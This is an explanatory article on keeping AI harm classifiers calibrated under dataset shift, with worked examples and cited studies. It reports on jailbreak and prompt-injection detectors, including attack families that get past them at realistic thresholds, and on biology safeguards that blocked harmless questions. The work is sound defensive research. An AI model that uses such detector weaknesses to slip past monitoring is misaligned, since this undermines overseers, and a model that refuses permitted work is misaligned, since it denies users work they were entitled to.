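# Keeping harm classifiers calibrated when their inputs change

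## What calibration means for a harm classifier, and how its inputs can change

A harm classifier, also called a guard model or safety classifier, scores how likely a request to an AI system, or the system's response, is to be harmful. Companies that run AI assistants use these classifiers to block requests, stop answers partway through, and pick out conversations for human review. A developer trains the classifier and calibrates its scores on one set of labelled examples (the source), then runs it on live traffic (the target). The target may stop resembling the source if the product attracts different users, moves into a specialised field such as biology, or changes what it allows. The scores can then stop matching the real chance of harm, which leads to wrong decisions based on them.

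### From a score to an action

Some guard models produce numbers directly. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe one that returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in its policy. Others are language models that write a verdict in words, and the developer has to extract a score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual recipe. Before it writes the verdict, the model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each word that could come next. The developer takes the logits z for the two possible verdicts and rescales them so that they sum to one:

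score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

If the logit for "unsafe" is 2 higher than the logit for "safe", the score is 0.88. This arithmetic doesn't ensure that 88% of items with that score are harmful.

The classifier flags every item that scores at or above a threshold, and the operator decides what happens next. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) built a guard that rescores an answer after each sentence and halts it once the score reaches the threshold. OpenAI's guide to its free moderation service, *Moderation*, recommends using scores as signals for an application's own policy, not as automatic blocks. The service returns a yes-or-no flag along with scores in 13 categories. In the guide's example, it flags a still from a war film for violence, which scores 0.86, but not for graphic violence, which scores 0.38.

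Four rates describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share that it does not flag. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Unlike the other three, precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful.

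Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also lowers the detection rate, by an amount that depends on how the scores are distributed. Ovalle and colleagues compared their classifier, Iris Content Guard, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a guard. On requests, the two had nearly equal F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate, at 88.8% and 88.5%. The researchers then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless requests. Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of the harmful requests, while DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Scores from reasoning models cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves few useful places to put a threshold.

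### Calibration, error rates and coverage

An operator can want three different guarantees from a classifier, and people often mistake one for another.

A harm classifier is calibrated when its scores match how often items are harmful, so that about 70% of the items scored 0.7 are harmful. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, write the condition as E[Y | f(X) = a] = a for every score a that the classifier f can give, where Y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. A calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 5% of requests are harmful, a classifier that gives every request a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

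A classifier can have a controlled error rate at one threshold, such as flagging no more than 2% of harmless items, without being calibrated. If a developer halves a calibrated classifier's scores and its threshold, it flags exactly the same items, but the scores no longer match how often items are harmful. Calibration alone also doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate.

Coverage is the probability that the set of labels a classifier outputs contains the true label. For a harm classifier, the set can contain "harmless", "harmful", both or, occasionally, neither. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can guarantee a chosen level of coverage as long as new items resemble the calibration items. However, 95% coverage does not mean that the classifier detects 95% of harmful requests. If 5% of requests are harmful, a classifier that always outputs "harmless" has 95%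 coverage and detects none of them. Gupta and colleagues consider data in which every item has an even chance of either label. A score of 0.5 is then exactly right for each item, but a classifier has to output both labels at least 90% of the time to reach 95% coverage.

Developers do not always publish evidence for the guarantee they describe. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the new model's scores as a more accurate measure of the probability of a violation, which is a claim about calibration. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports its results as areas under the precision-recall curve, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. That measure depends only on how the scores rank the items, so it cannot confirm or refute the calibration claim.

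### Measuring calibration

The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. The developer sorts labelled items into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of harmful items, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |average score in bin − share harmful in bin|

Liu and colleagues use a variant that bins the model's confidence in whichever label it predicts and compares it with accuracy; by that measure the nine guard models they tested were all off by more than ten percentage points on average. Binning the harm score itself is more convenient here, because the threshold acts on that score. Here is an invented example with 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful:

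| Score range | Requests | Average score | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 900 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 40 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.023, or 2.3%. It is low mainly because the gap is only 1 percentage point for the 900 requests that nobody would think of flagging. Among the 100 requests that score above 0.2, where any sensible threshold would lie, the average gap is 14 percentage points, and the classifier is always overconfident. Harm is rare in most traffic, so a low ECE over all traffic is weak evidence that the higher scores are calibrated.

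The Brier score is the average of (score − Y)², the squared difference between the score and the true label. If every request in a bin has that bin's average score, the Brier score in the example is about 0.029. Only 0.002 of this comes from miscalibration. The rest arises because bins mix harmful and harmless requests, which changing the bins' scores cannot separate. The classifier that gives every request 0.05 has an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score, 0.0475, because it does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at all. It makes sense to report both metrics, since a developer cannot tell from the Brier score alone whether the problem is calibration or distinguishing the two kinds of request.

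### How the inputs can change

Let x be an item and y its label. The joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of item and label, can be written in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be written as p(x)p(y|x), where p(x) is the mix of inputs and p(y|x) is the chance that a given input is harmful. It can also be written as p(y)p(x|y), where p(y) is the base rate and p(x|y) describes what harmful and harmless items look like. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses "dataset shift" for any difference in the joint distribution between source and target, and sorts the cases by which factor changes.

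A covariate shift is a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) the same. For example, a general assistant might become popular with nurses, so that questions about drug doses go from rare to common while each question is as likely to be harmful as before. A classifier would stay calibrated under this shift if its score equalled p(y|x) for every input. But real classifiers are at best calibrated on average over the inputs that share a score, and a covariate shift can change that average. Suppose half of the requests scoring 0.3 in the source are of a type that is harmful 50% of the time, and the rest are of a type that is harmful 10% of the time. On average, 30% are harmful, so the score is calibrated. If the second type grows to 90% of the requests with that score, only 14% of requests scoring 0.3 are harmful, even though each type is as likely to be harmful as before.

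Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, occurs when p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with pneumonia. During an outbreak, more patients have the disease, but its effect on a chest X-ray is the same. In moderation, a public quarrel might triple the number of harassing messages without changing how either harassing or ordinary messages read. Precision and calibration would then change, but the detection rate and false-positive rate at a fixed threshold would not, since each describes only one of the two groups.

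Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so the same input now has a different chance of being labelled harmful. For example, a platform might forbid instructions for picking locks that it used to allow. Differences between policies have the same effect. Ovalle and colleagues had two language models judge public safety benchmarks against the Iris policy, and both judges agreed that the original label conflicted with the policy for 16.0% of requests and 16.2% of responses. A classifier calibrated to the benchmark labels would therefore start out with wrong probabilities for many requests and responses under the Iris policy, even if the text were identical.

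These categories are harder to separate in practice. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use covariate shift for problems where the input causes the label, and label shift for problems where the label causes the input. Moderation can fit either description, depending on what "harmful" means. If it means that a reviewer applying the policy would object to the text, the text determines the label, but if it means that the user intends harm, the intention produces the text. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) adds that the same change can satisfy both definitions unless they are worded carefully. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that this happens, for example, when the text completely determines the label.

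The choice still matters, because each assumption leads to a different repair. Lipton and colleagues note that when only the source data has labels, a classifier can't be corrected without some assumption about what has stayed the same. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) studies a broader class of changes that includes both covariate and label shift, and reports that estimates under those two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues also listed cases in which both factors of the joint distribution change freely, and considered them impossible to solve.

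The target may also contain a new class, meaning a label with p(y) = 0 in the source and a positive probability in the target. Lipton and colleagues have to rule this out because their method needs the ratio of the two probabilities and would divide by zero. OpenAI's 2024 moderation model added two categories, for advice on wrongdoing and for advice on violent wrongdoing. An operator whose users began asking for such advice before the upgrade would have had no score for it. Even now, a low score can mean that a category was not checked, because the OpenAI service returns 0 for an image sent without text in every category that does not support images, including hate and harassment. A new class is harder to notice if the classifier has only one score for all harm, since the new material still falls under "harmful" but looks like none of the harmful examples in the source.

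The classifier can also change while the traffic stays the same. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns that policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration.

### A guard model moves to a biology assistant

Suppose a company has calibrated a guard model on general chat, where 5% of requests are harmful. At its threshold the detection rate is 90% and the false-positive rate is 2%. The company now puts the same model, with the same threshold, in front of a research assistant for biologists, where 0.5% of requests are harmful. Per 100,000 requests:

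| | General chat | Biology, same error rates | Biology, 9% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful and flagged | 4,500 | 450 | 450 |
| Harmless but flagged | 1,900 | 1,990 | 8,955 |
| Precision | 70% | 18% | 5% |

The middle column shows pure label shift. The classifier is just as accurate as before on both harmful and harmless requests, but its precision falls from 70% to 18% because there are a tenth as many harmful requests and slightly more harmless ones.

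The last column is probably closer to what would happen. Harmless requests from biologists mention pathogens, toxins and gene editing, and a model that learned from general chat is likely to score many of them high. The 9% is an assumption, but smaller changes in input also shift false-positive rates. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of general chat logs flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of another. Precision in the biology assistant is now about 5%, so reviewers read about twenty flagged requests for each harmful one. Total flags have also risen, from 6,400 to 9,405, and a manager who watched only that number might conclude that harm was increasing when it had fallen by 90%.

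Label shift cannot explain the last column, because harmless requests no longer look the way they did. Covariate shift can, provided that each particular request is still as likely to be harmful as before. That is doubtful here, because a question about growing a virus may well be more innocent when it comes from a platform full of virologists. If the label depends on intent, there is some concept shift as well.

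### Acting on a wrong probability

Let c_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless item, c_FN the cost of missing a harmful one, and p the probability that the item is harmful. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and letting the item through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this rule, which also allows for losses from correct decisions. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold is 0.1. The formula doesn't include the base rate because p must already account for it. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, therefore state the rule for calibrated models and assume a fixed base rate. They also use the rule to interpret the Brier score, which is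 proportional to the loss from a classifier's errors, averaged over every possible weighting of misses against wrong flags. This makes the score a reasonable measure for an operator who doesn't yet know the right weighting, though critics have objected that the average includes weightings nobody would consider.

When p is wrong, the rule can lead to the wrong action. For example, a classifier that was calibrated on general chat might give a request in the biology assistant a score of 0.3. If only the base rate has changed, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the request is harmful at about 4%. When missing a harmful request is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the company should let this request through, but the classifier flags it because its score is above 0.1. The same mistake occurs for every score from 0.1 to about 0.54.

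The losses are larger with the 9% false-positive rate. If a wrong flag counts as one unit of loss and a miss as nine, the classifier's errors add up to 9,405 units per 100,000 biology requests. If the company switched the classifier off, it would miss all 500 harmful requests, and the loss would be 4,500 units. In general chat, the same classifier reduced the loss from 45,000 units to 6,400.

This verdict depends heavily on how much more harm a missed request does than a wrong flag. A ratio of nine to one may be far too low for biology, where a single missed request could contribute to a serious accident or attack. At a thousand to one, the threshold drops to about 0.001, and the classifier with 5% precision reduces the total harm from 500,000 units to about 59,000. The harm from a wrong flag also varies, since a short delay for human review hurts a researcher much less than a refusal.

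## Testing the classifier in the domain where it will be used

The 9% false-positive rate in the biology assistant was an assumption, which the company can replace with a measurement before launch. A sensible test begins with whole datasets that the classifier has never seen, to find out whether it recognises harm or only the style of its training examples. The company then sets the threshold using real harmless requests and measures how much of each type of harm the classifier detects at that threshold. The threshold has to be set first because any classifier can detect all harm by flagging every request. Finally, the company compares the classifier's scores with the share of requests that are harmful.

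### Holding out whole datasets

Developers usually test a classifier on examples set aside at random from the collections they trained it on. A classifier can pass this test by learning to recognise which collection an example came from. If every email in the training data is harmless, the classifier can label anything that looks like an email as harmless and be right almost every time, in both the training and test examples. It will then miss a harmful request that somebody puts in an email.

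Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters. The study used 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. Some of the malicious prompts ask directly for harmful content. Others are jailbreaks, which are meant to get around a model's safety training, or prompt injections, which are meant to override an AI system's instructions, often from inside an email or document that the system reads. The main classifier was a linear probe, a simple statistical model whose input is the internal activations of a language model, here Llama-3.1-8B, as it processes the prompt. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a task, then left out each dataset in turn, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the one left out.

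The main measure was AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe's AUC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets left out, so the share of pairs it put in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

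Part of this drop may come from the way Fomin calculated it. The pooled AUC compares scores from separately trained probes, whose scales can differ. Accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't have this problem, also fell, from 97.9% to 96.7% in the mildest case and from 94.5% to 69.1% in the worst. Results also varied between datasets that seem alike, so testing on one held-out dataset is not enough. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but at a threshold of 0.5 the probe detected 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

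Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-encodes activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It was right 89.1% of the time on the raw activations that the main probe used. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap; their effects on accuracy ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points. Giving small datasets more weight lowered accuracy by 0.5 or 1.0 points, depending on the formula, and balancing the categories of attack lowered it by 0.8. These weights even out the influence of datasets or categories but don't estimate how common each input is in the target domain, so the results are weak evidence about importance weighting. Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that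 best identified the dataset lowered accuracy the most. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, which suggests that some of the information about a prompt's source is also information about harm.

An operator who buys a finished guard model can't retrain it with a dataset left out. The closest substitute is to test it on data the developer cannot have used, such as requests collected in the new domain after the model's release. Even a held-out dataset can overstate accuracy if the training data includes a similar one. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

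### Setting the threshold on real requests

To allow a false-positive rate of 5%, a developer scores a sample of harmless requests and sets the threshold so that 5% of the scores are above it. This works for requests that resemble those in the sample, but many developers use curated prompts, which tend to be tidier than what people type.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested five jailbreak detectors on each of four chat models. Four of the detectors read a language model's internal signals, and a simpler one measures how unusual the text is. They set thresholds for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real users. The false-positive rate of one detector, MTK, ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the chat models. On WildChat, another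 collection of real messages, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model.

A sample of 200 prompts is small, but chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. Thresholds for MTK from equally small samples of ToxicChat also came closer to the target, so the kind of prompts in the sample mattered more than how many there were.

When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on real messages, false positives came down, and so did detection. Their results for a linear probe, with detection averaged over twelve families of jailbreak, were:

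| Chat model | False-positive rate on ToxicChat, threshold from Dolly | Detection, threshold from Dolly | Detection, threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A developer who tested the Llama-2 probe only on curated prompts would report 95% detection at 5% false positives. On real messages, the probe doesn't reach that detection rate at that false positive rate. Before comparing vendors' detection rates, a buyer should therefore ask which harmless prompts each vendor used.

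The biology company can run its guard model silently during a pilot, recording scores and blocking nothing. If the model flags 90 of 1,000 harmless requests, the false-positive rate is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 11%, which rules out the 2% measured on general chat. Before labeling any requests, the company can get a first estimate of this rate from the share of all requests flagged (9.4% in the example). The two are close when only 0.5% of requests are harmful, because nearly all flags then fall on harmless ones. This shortcut fails if harmful requests are more common than the company thinks. Pilot users may also be better behaved than later users.

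Suppose the company now raises the threshold until the classifier flags 2% of harmless biology requests, and detection falls from 90% to 60%. Per 100,000 requests, the classifier flags 300 harmful requests and 1,990 harmless ones, so precision rises from 5% to 13%. If a wrong flag counts as one unit of loss and a miss as nine, the losses total 3,790 units, which is now less than the 4,500 units lost with no classifier. If a miss counts as a thousand units, however, raising the threshold increases the losses from about 59,000 units to 202,000. A company that gives misses that much weight should keep the old threshold and hire more reviewers.

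### Detection for each type of harm

A classifier can have a high AUROC and still detect no attacks at the threshold the operator uses. Suppose every request in one family of attacks scores higher than 93% of harmless requests and lower than the other 7%. The AUROC for that family is 0.93. If the operator allows 5% false positives, the threshold is higher than every score in the family, so the classifier detects none of these attacks. It would detect all of them if the operator allowed 8%.

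Tehabsim and colleagues found a case almost this extreme. On Llama-2, MTK detected 11.4% of one family of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. On Llama-3, it caught only 0.2% of the same family, despite an AUROC of 0.918. In 11 of 16 pairs of internal detector and chat model, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. When the allowed false-positive rate was cut to 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although the average AUROC was as high as 0.962.

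Average detection rates hide the same weakness. MTK averaged 57% on Llama-2, but it caught 96% of one attack family and 3% of another. An attacker who learns which family gets through has no reason to use the others, so the lowest rate can matter more than the average.

Changing a classifier to catch one family of malicious prompts can make it worse at catching others. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 stored examples, half of them malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with ones that resembled a family it was missing. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the targeted family also fell. After any such change, the operator has to retest the classifier on every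 type of harm.

These detection rates were measured on published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so they are weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch newly written evasive prompts. The rates also count every attempt, whether or not it would have worked, and a missed prompt often doesn't lead to a harmful outcome. When the researchers checked by hand 40 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

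For the biology company, the main difficulty is finding harmful requests to test on. A random sample of 1,000 requests contains about five harmful ones, so to collect 50 examples of each of four equally common types, the company would have to label about 40,000 requests. In practice it will need experts to write test requests, and the measured detection rate will then be only as accurate as their guesses about real misuse. Even if the classifier catches all 50 examples of a type, its true miss rate for that type could still be almost 6%.

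### Measuring calibration error

The nine guard models that Liu and colleagues tested were much better calibrated on some of the 12 public benchmarks than on others. The models' average expected calibration error (ECE) on requests ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4% on one benchmark to 33.8% on another. On most benchmarks the models were overconfident and made many predictions with at least 90% confidence.

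WildGuard classified requests well but was poorly calibrated on a set that included many jailbreaks, with an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. If both figures follow the usual definitions, overconfidence can't be the main cause of the miscalibration. With that F1, at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 points of the ECE must therefore come from predictions that were right more often than their confidence implied. An operator who assumed the usual overconfidence and lowered the confidence of every prediction would probably have made the calibration of these predictions worse.

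The proportion of harmful requests in the test set also affects ECE. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 68.1% on the HarmBench requests, all of which are harmful. Even a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on ordinary traffic would do badly on such a set. In ordinary traffic, 30% of the requests it scores 0.7 are harmless. The test set leaves those out, so the classifier looks underconfident. A large ECE on an all-harmful benchmark mostly shows that the classifier missed harmful requests. An operator needs a sample of its own traffic to learn whether scores match frequencies there.

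A classifier that scores responses needs another check whenever the assistant's underlying model changes. Liu and colleagues grouped responses by the model that wrote them and found that WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% for Qwen's responses to 37.3% for Koala's. They also found that Llama Guard 3's scores for responses depended partly on the request. When they replaced responses with a single blank space, it gave the blank an average probability of being safe of 62.9% after harmless requests and 16.4% after harmful ones. In a biology assistant, a classifier like this might flag a careful refusal because the question sounded alarming.

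Fomin did not measure ECE but found the threshold with the best F1 for each held-out dataset that contained both harmful and harmless prompts. These thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Differences in base rate account for some of that spread, since the best threshold for F1 depends on how common harm is. Still, an operator who copied the threshold from one of these datasets to another could make the classifier much less useful.

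To measure calibration in the biology assistant, the company could label 100 requests from each score range rather than a random sample, in which nearly all requests would have scores near zero. It would then weight each range by its share of traffic when computing the ECE. It can later use the same labels to recalibrate the scores.

### Results from specialised fields

The largest comparison across fields is *POLY-GUARD* (2025), by Kang, Chen and colleagues. They collected more than 150 policy documents for eight domains, such as finance, law and cybersecurity, and extracted over 1,000 safety rules. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with harmless examples on the same subjects. The researchers ran 19 guard models on the result. These are some of the F1 scores, in per cent:

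| Guard model | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 4 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| LlamaGuard 3 (1B) | 50.4 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| WildGuard | 56.6 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |

Half of the examples are harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7%, and one that flagged a random half would have about 50%. Many of the scores in the table are below 66.7%. One reason Kang and colleagues conclude that larger guard models are not always better is that the small version of LlamaGuard 3 had a higher average F1 than the version with eight times as many parameters. But the small version's scores are close to what random flagging would produce, so this comparison is weak evidence about size.

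LlamaGuard 4 performs well on cybersecurity but detected only 3.8% of violations of the rules drawn from the EU AI Act. Some of that gap is probably concept shift. The Act restricts practices that a general content policy may not cover, and a guard model can't be expected to flag what its own policy allows. The cause matters to operators because a classifier that applies the wrong policy needs new rules or new training, and moving its threshold won't help.

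Newer versions of a classifier also need retesting. On examples based on Instagram's policies, average F1 rose from 29.4% for the first LlamaGuard to 60.5% for the fourth, but on hate speech the fourth version was slightly worse than the third (73.4% compared with 77.7%).

A classifier moved to a new field can miss more harmful inputs or flag more harmless ones. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained prompt-injection detectors on general text and tested them on medical, legal, financial and programming text, with 250 harmless prompts and 250 attacks in each field. They fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, in five training runs. It was nearly perfect on medical and financial text. On programming text it detected only 43.5% of attacks on average, while flagging 2.9% of harmless prompts. On legal text it detected 99.2% of attacks but flagged 25.4% of harmless prompts. This false-positive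 rate is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points across the runs, but a much simpler detector based on word counts flagged a similar 25.2%. The word-count detector caught 91.6% of the attacks in programming text, so the weakness there was particular to DistilBERT. DistilBERT's combined F1 over all four fields was 0.89, which doesn't reveal either problem.

The same study includes a case similar to that of biologists who ask about toxins. Shire and Kim took 872 harmless prompts about security, system instructions and similar subjects from public collections. Their best detector, which had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data, flagged 31.4% of them. They chose the prompts for their subject, so this figure is closer to the false-positive rate that a security researcher would experience and is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic.

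Raising the threshold didn't solve this. No threshold brought false positives on these prompts down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above; the best result for the same detector averaged 22.6%. The researchers examined one run more closely, using a larger set of harmless prompts that included these. In that run, 32% of the prompts scored 0.9 or higher and very few scored in the middle. A threshold high enough to let the high-scoring prompts through would also let many attacks through.

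Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false positives on test prompts written for the benchmark, but a large share of the false positives on prompts from public collections remained. If the biology company's own staff write both the harmless training examples and the harmless test requests, the test may likewise show a drop in false positives that real biologists won't notice.

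A change in who writes the text can be as damaging to a classifier's performance as a change of subject. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, studied a self-harm detector. Developers often train such detectors on human-written posts, such as those on social media, and test them on similar posts. In an AI product, the detector also has to read text written by a language model, on any subject. Zhang and Ren report that false refusals made such detectors almost unusable in this setting. They considered two possible causes, the wider range of subjects and the switch from human to machine text. A test before launch should measure the two effects separately, for example by comparing results on human and machine text about the same subjects.

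### The biology classifiers on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass requests on some topics to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic described the safeguards as conservative and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A day later, The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic at first sent almost all biology queries to the fallback, and that users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

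The low average is compatible with the complaints. If 1% of sessions were about biology and the safeguards triggered in every one of them, biology would add only one percentage point to the overall rate. An average over all users is therefore very weak evidence about a field in which few of them work.

The complaints are evidence of a high false-positive rate, but not of miscalibrated scores. Constantin reports that Anthropic had found in its own tests that the model could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. When a miss could do that much harm, the threshold should be low enough to flag many harmless requests, even if the scores are well calibrated.

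Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing across its products. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks on everyday health and educational questions, such as what a lab result means. According to Constantin, Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content. Anthropic continued to restrict work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology, so researchers in those fields may have gained less than the overall figure suggests.

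A fallback is a flag, so the 85% describes a fall in the number of flags. It does not reveal how many of the lost flags were on harmful requests. The invented biology assistant from earlier, which is not an estimate of Anthropic's rates, shows how much this leaves open. Per 100,000 requests:

| | Before | 85% fewer flags, all from harmless requests | 85% fewer flags of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
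| Harmful and flagged | 450 | 450 | 68 |
| Harmless but flagged | 8,955 | 961 | 1,343 |
| Total flagged | 9,405 | 1,411 | 1,411 |
| False-positive rate | 9.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 14% |

Ordinary users would hardly notice a difference between the last two columns, and the drop in fallbacks would look the same in both, although one classifier still catches most harmful requests and the other misses most of them. A developer would aim for the first outcome, and rewriting the rules is a more promising way to get there than just raising the threshold.

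The new rules may also allow some requests that the old rules restricted, so flags on those requests that used to be correct would now be false positives. Part of the 85% may therefore come from a change in what counts as harmful rather than from better recognition of harm. A developer can separate these effects by running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, each at the threshold it uses in the product, and reporting the miss rate for each type of harm under both sets of rules.

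## Finding out what changed and recalibrating with new labels

The biology assistant produces 9,405 flags per 100,000 requests, compared with 6,400 in general chat. Its users may be asking more harmless questions that look dangerous, or more of them may be trying to cause harm. The company should lower the scores in the first case and hire reviewers in the second. It can't tell which case it faces from unlabelled traffic, however much it collects, but it probably can by labelling thirty well-chosen requests.

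### Two worlds with the same traffic

Two versions of the biology assistant could receive the same 100,000 requests, word for word. In both, many people ask how to grow a particular virus. In one version, nearly all of these people are vaccine researchers, and in the other, most of them want to hurt someone. The classifier's only input is the text, so it gives the same scores and flags the same requests in both.

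| Per 100,000 requests | More harmless biology questions | More misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Harmful | 500 | 8,415 |
| Harmful and flagged | 450 | 7,573 |
| Harmless but flagged | 8,955 | 1,832 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 9% | 2% |
| Precision | 5% | 81% |

The misuse column fits label shift because it has the same detection and false-positive rates as general chat but a higher base rate, 8.4% instead of 5%. The other column is the biology assistant from the earlier sections. Every statistic the company can compute from the requests, such as the average score or the number of questions about viruses, is the same in both worlds.

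Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Someone who knows the source distribution perfectly, including its labels, and the exact mix of inputs in the target can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possible value for p(y|x) there. Covariate shift and label shift are both assumptions that do this, but they can lead to different answers. In the biology example, a crude form of covariate shift assumes that flagged and unflagged requests are each as likely to be harmful as they are in general chat. The company would then expect the classifier to be wrong on 3.3% of requests, compared with 2.7% under label shift. In the world with more harmless questions, the true figure is 9.0%.

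Garg and colleagues also offer a practical estimator, average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source items above it equals the classifier's accuracy on the source. The share of target items above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy on the target. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It would still give the same estimate for both biology worlds, and the researchers acknowledge that it must fail under some shifts. An operator with many products could use it to decide which product's items to label first.

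An older result separates what unlabelled data can reveal from what it can't. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, showed that, apart from a term for sampling error,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

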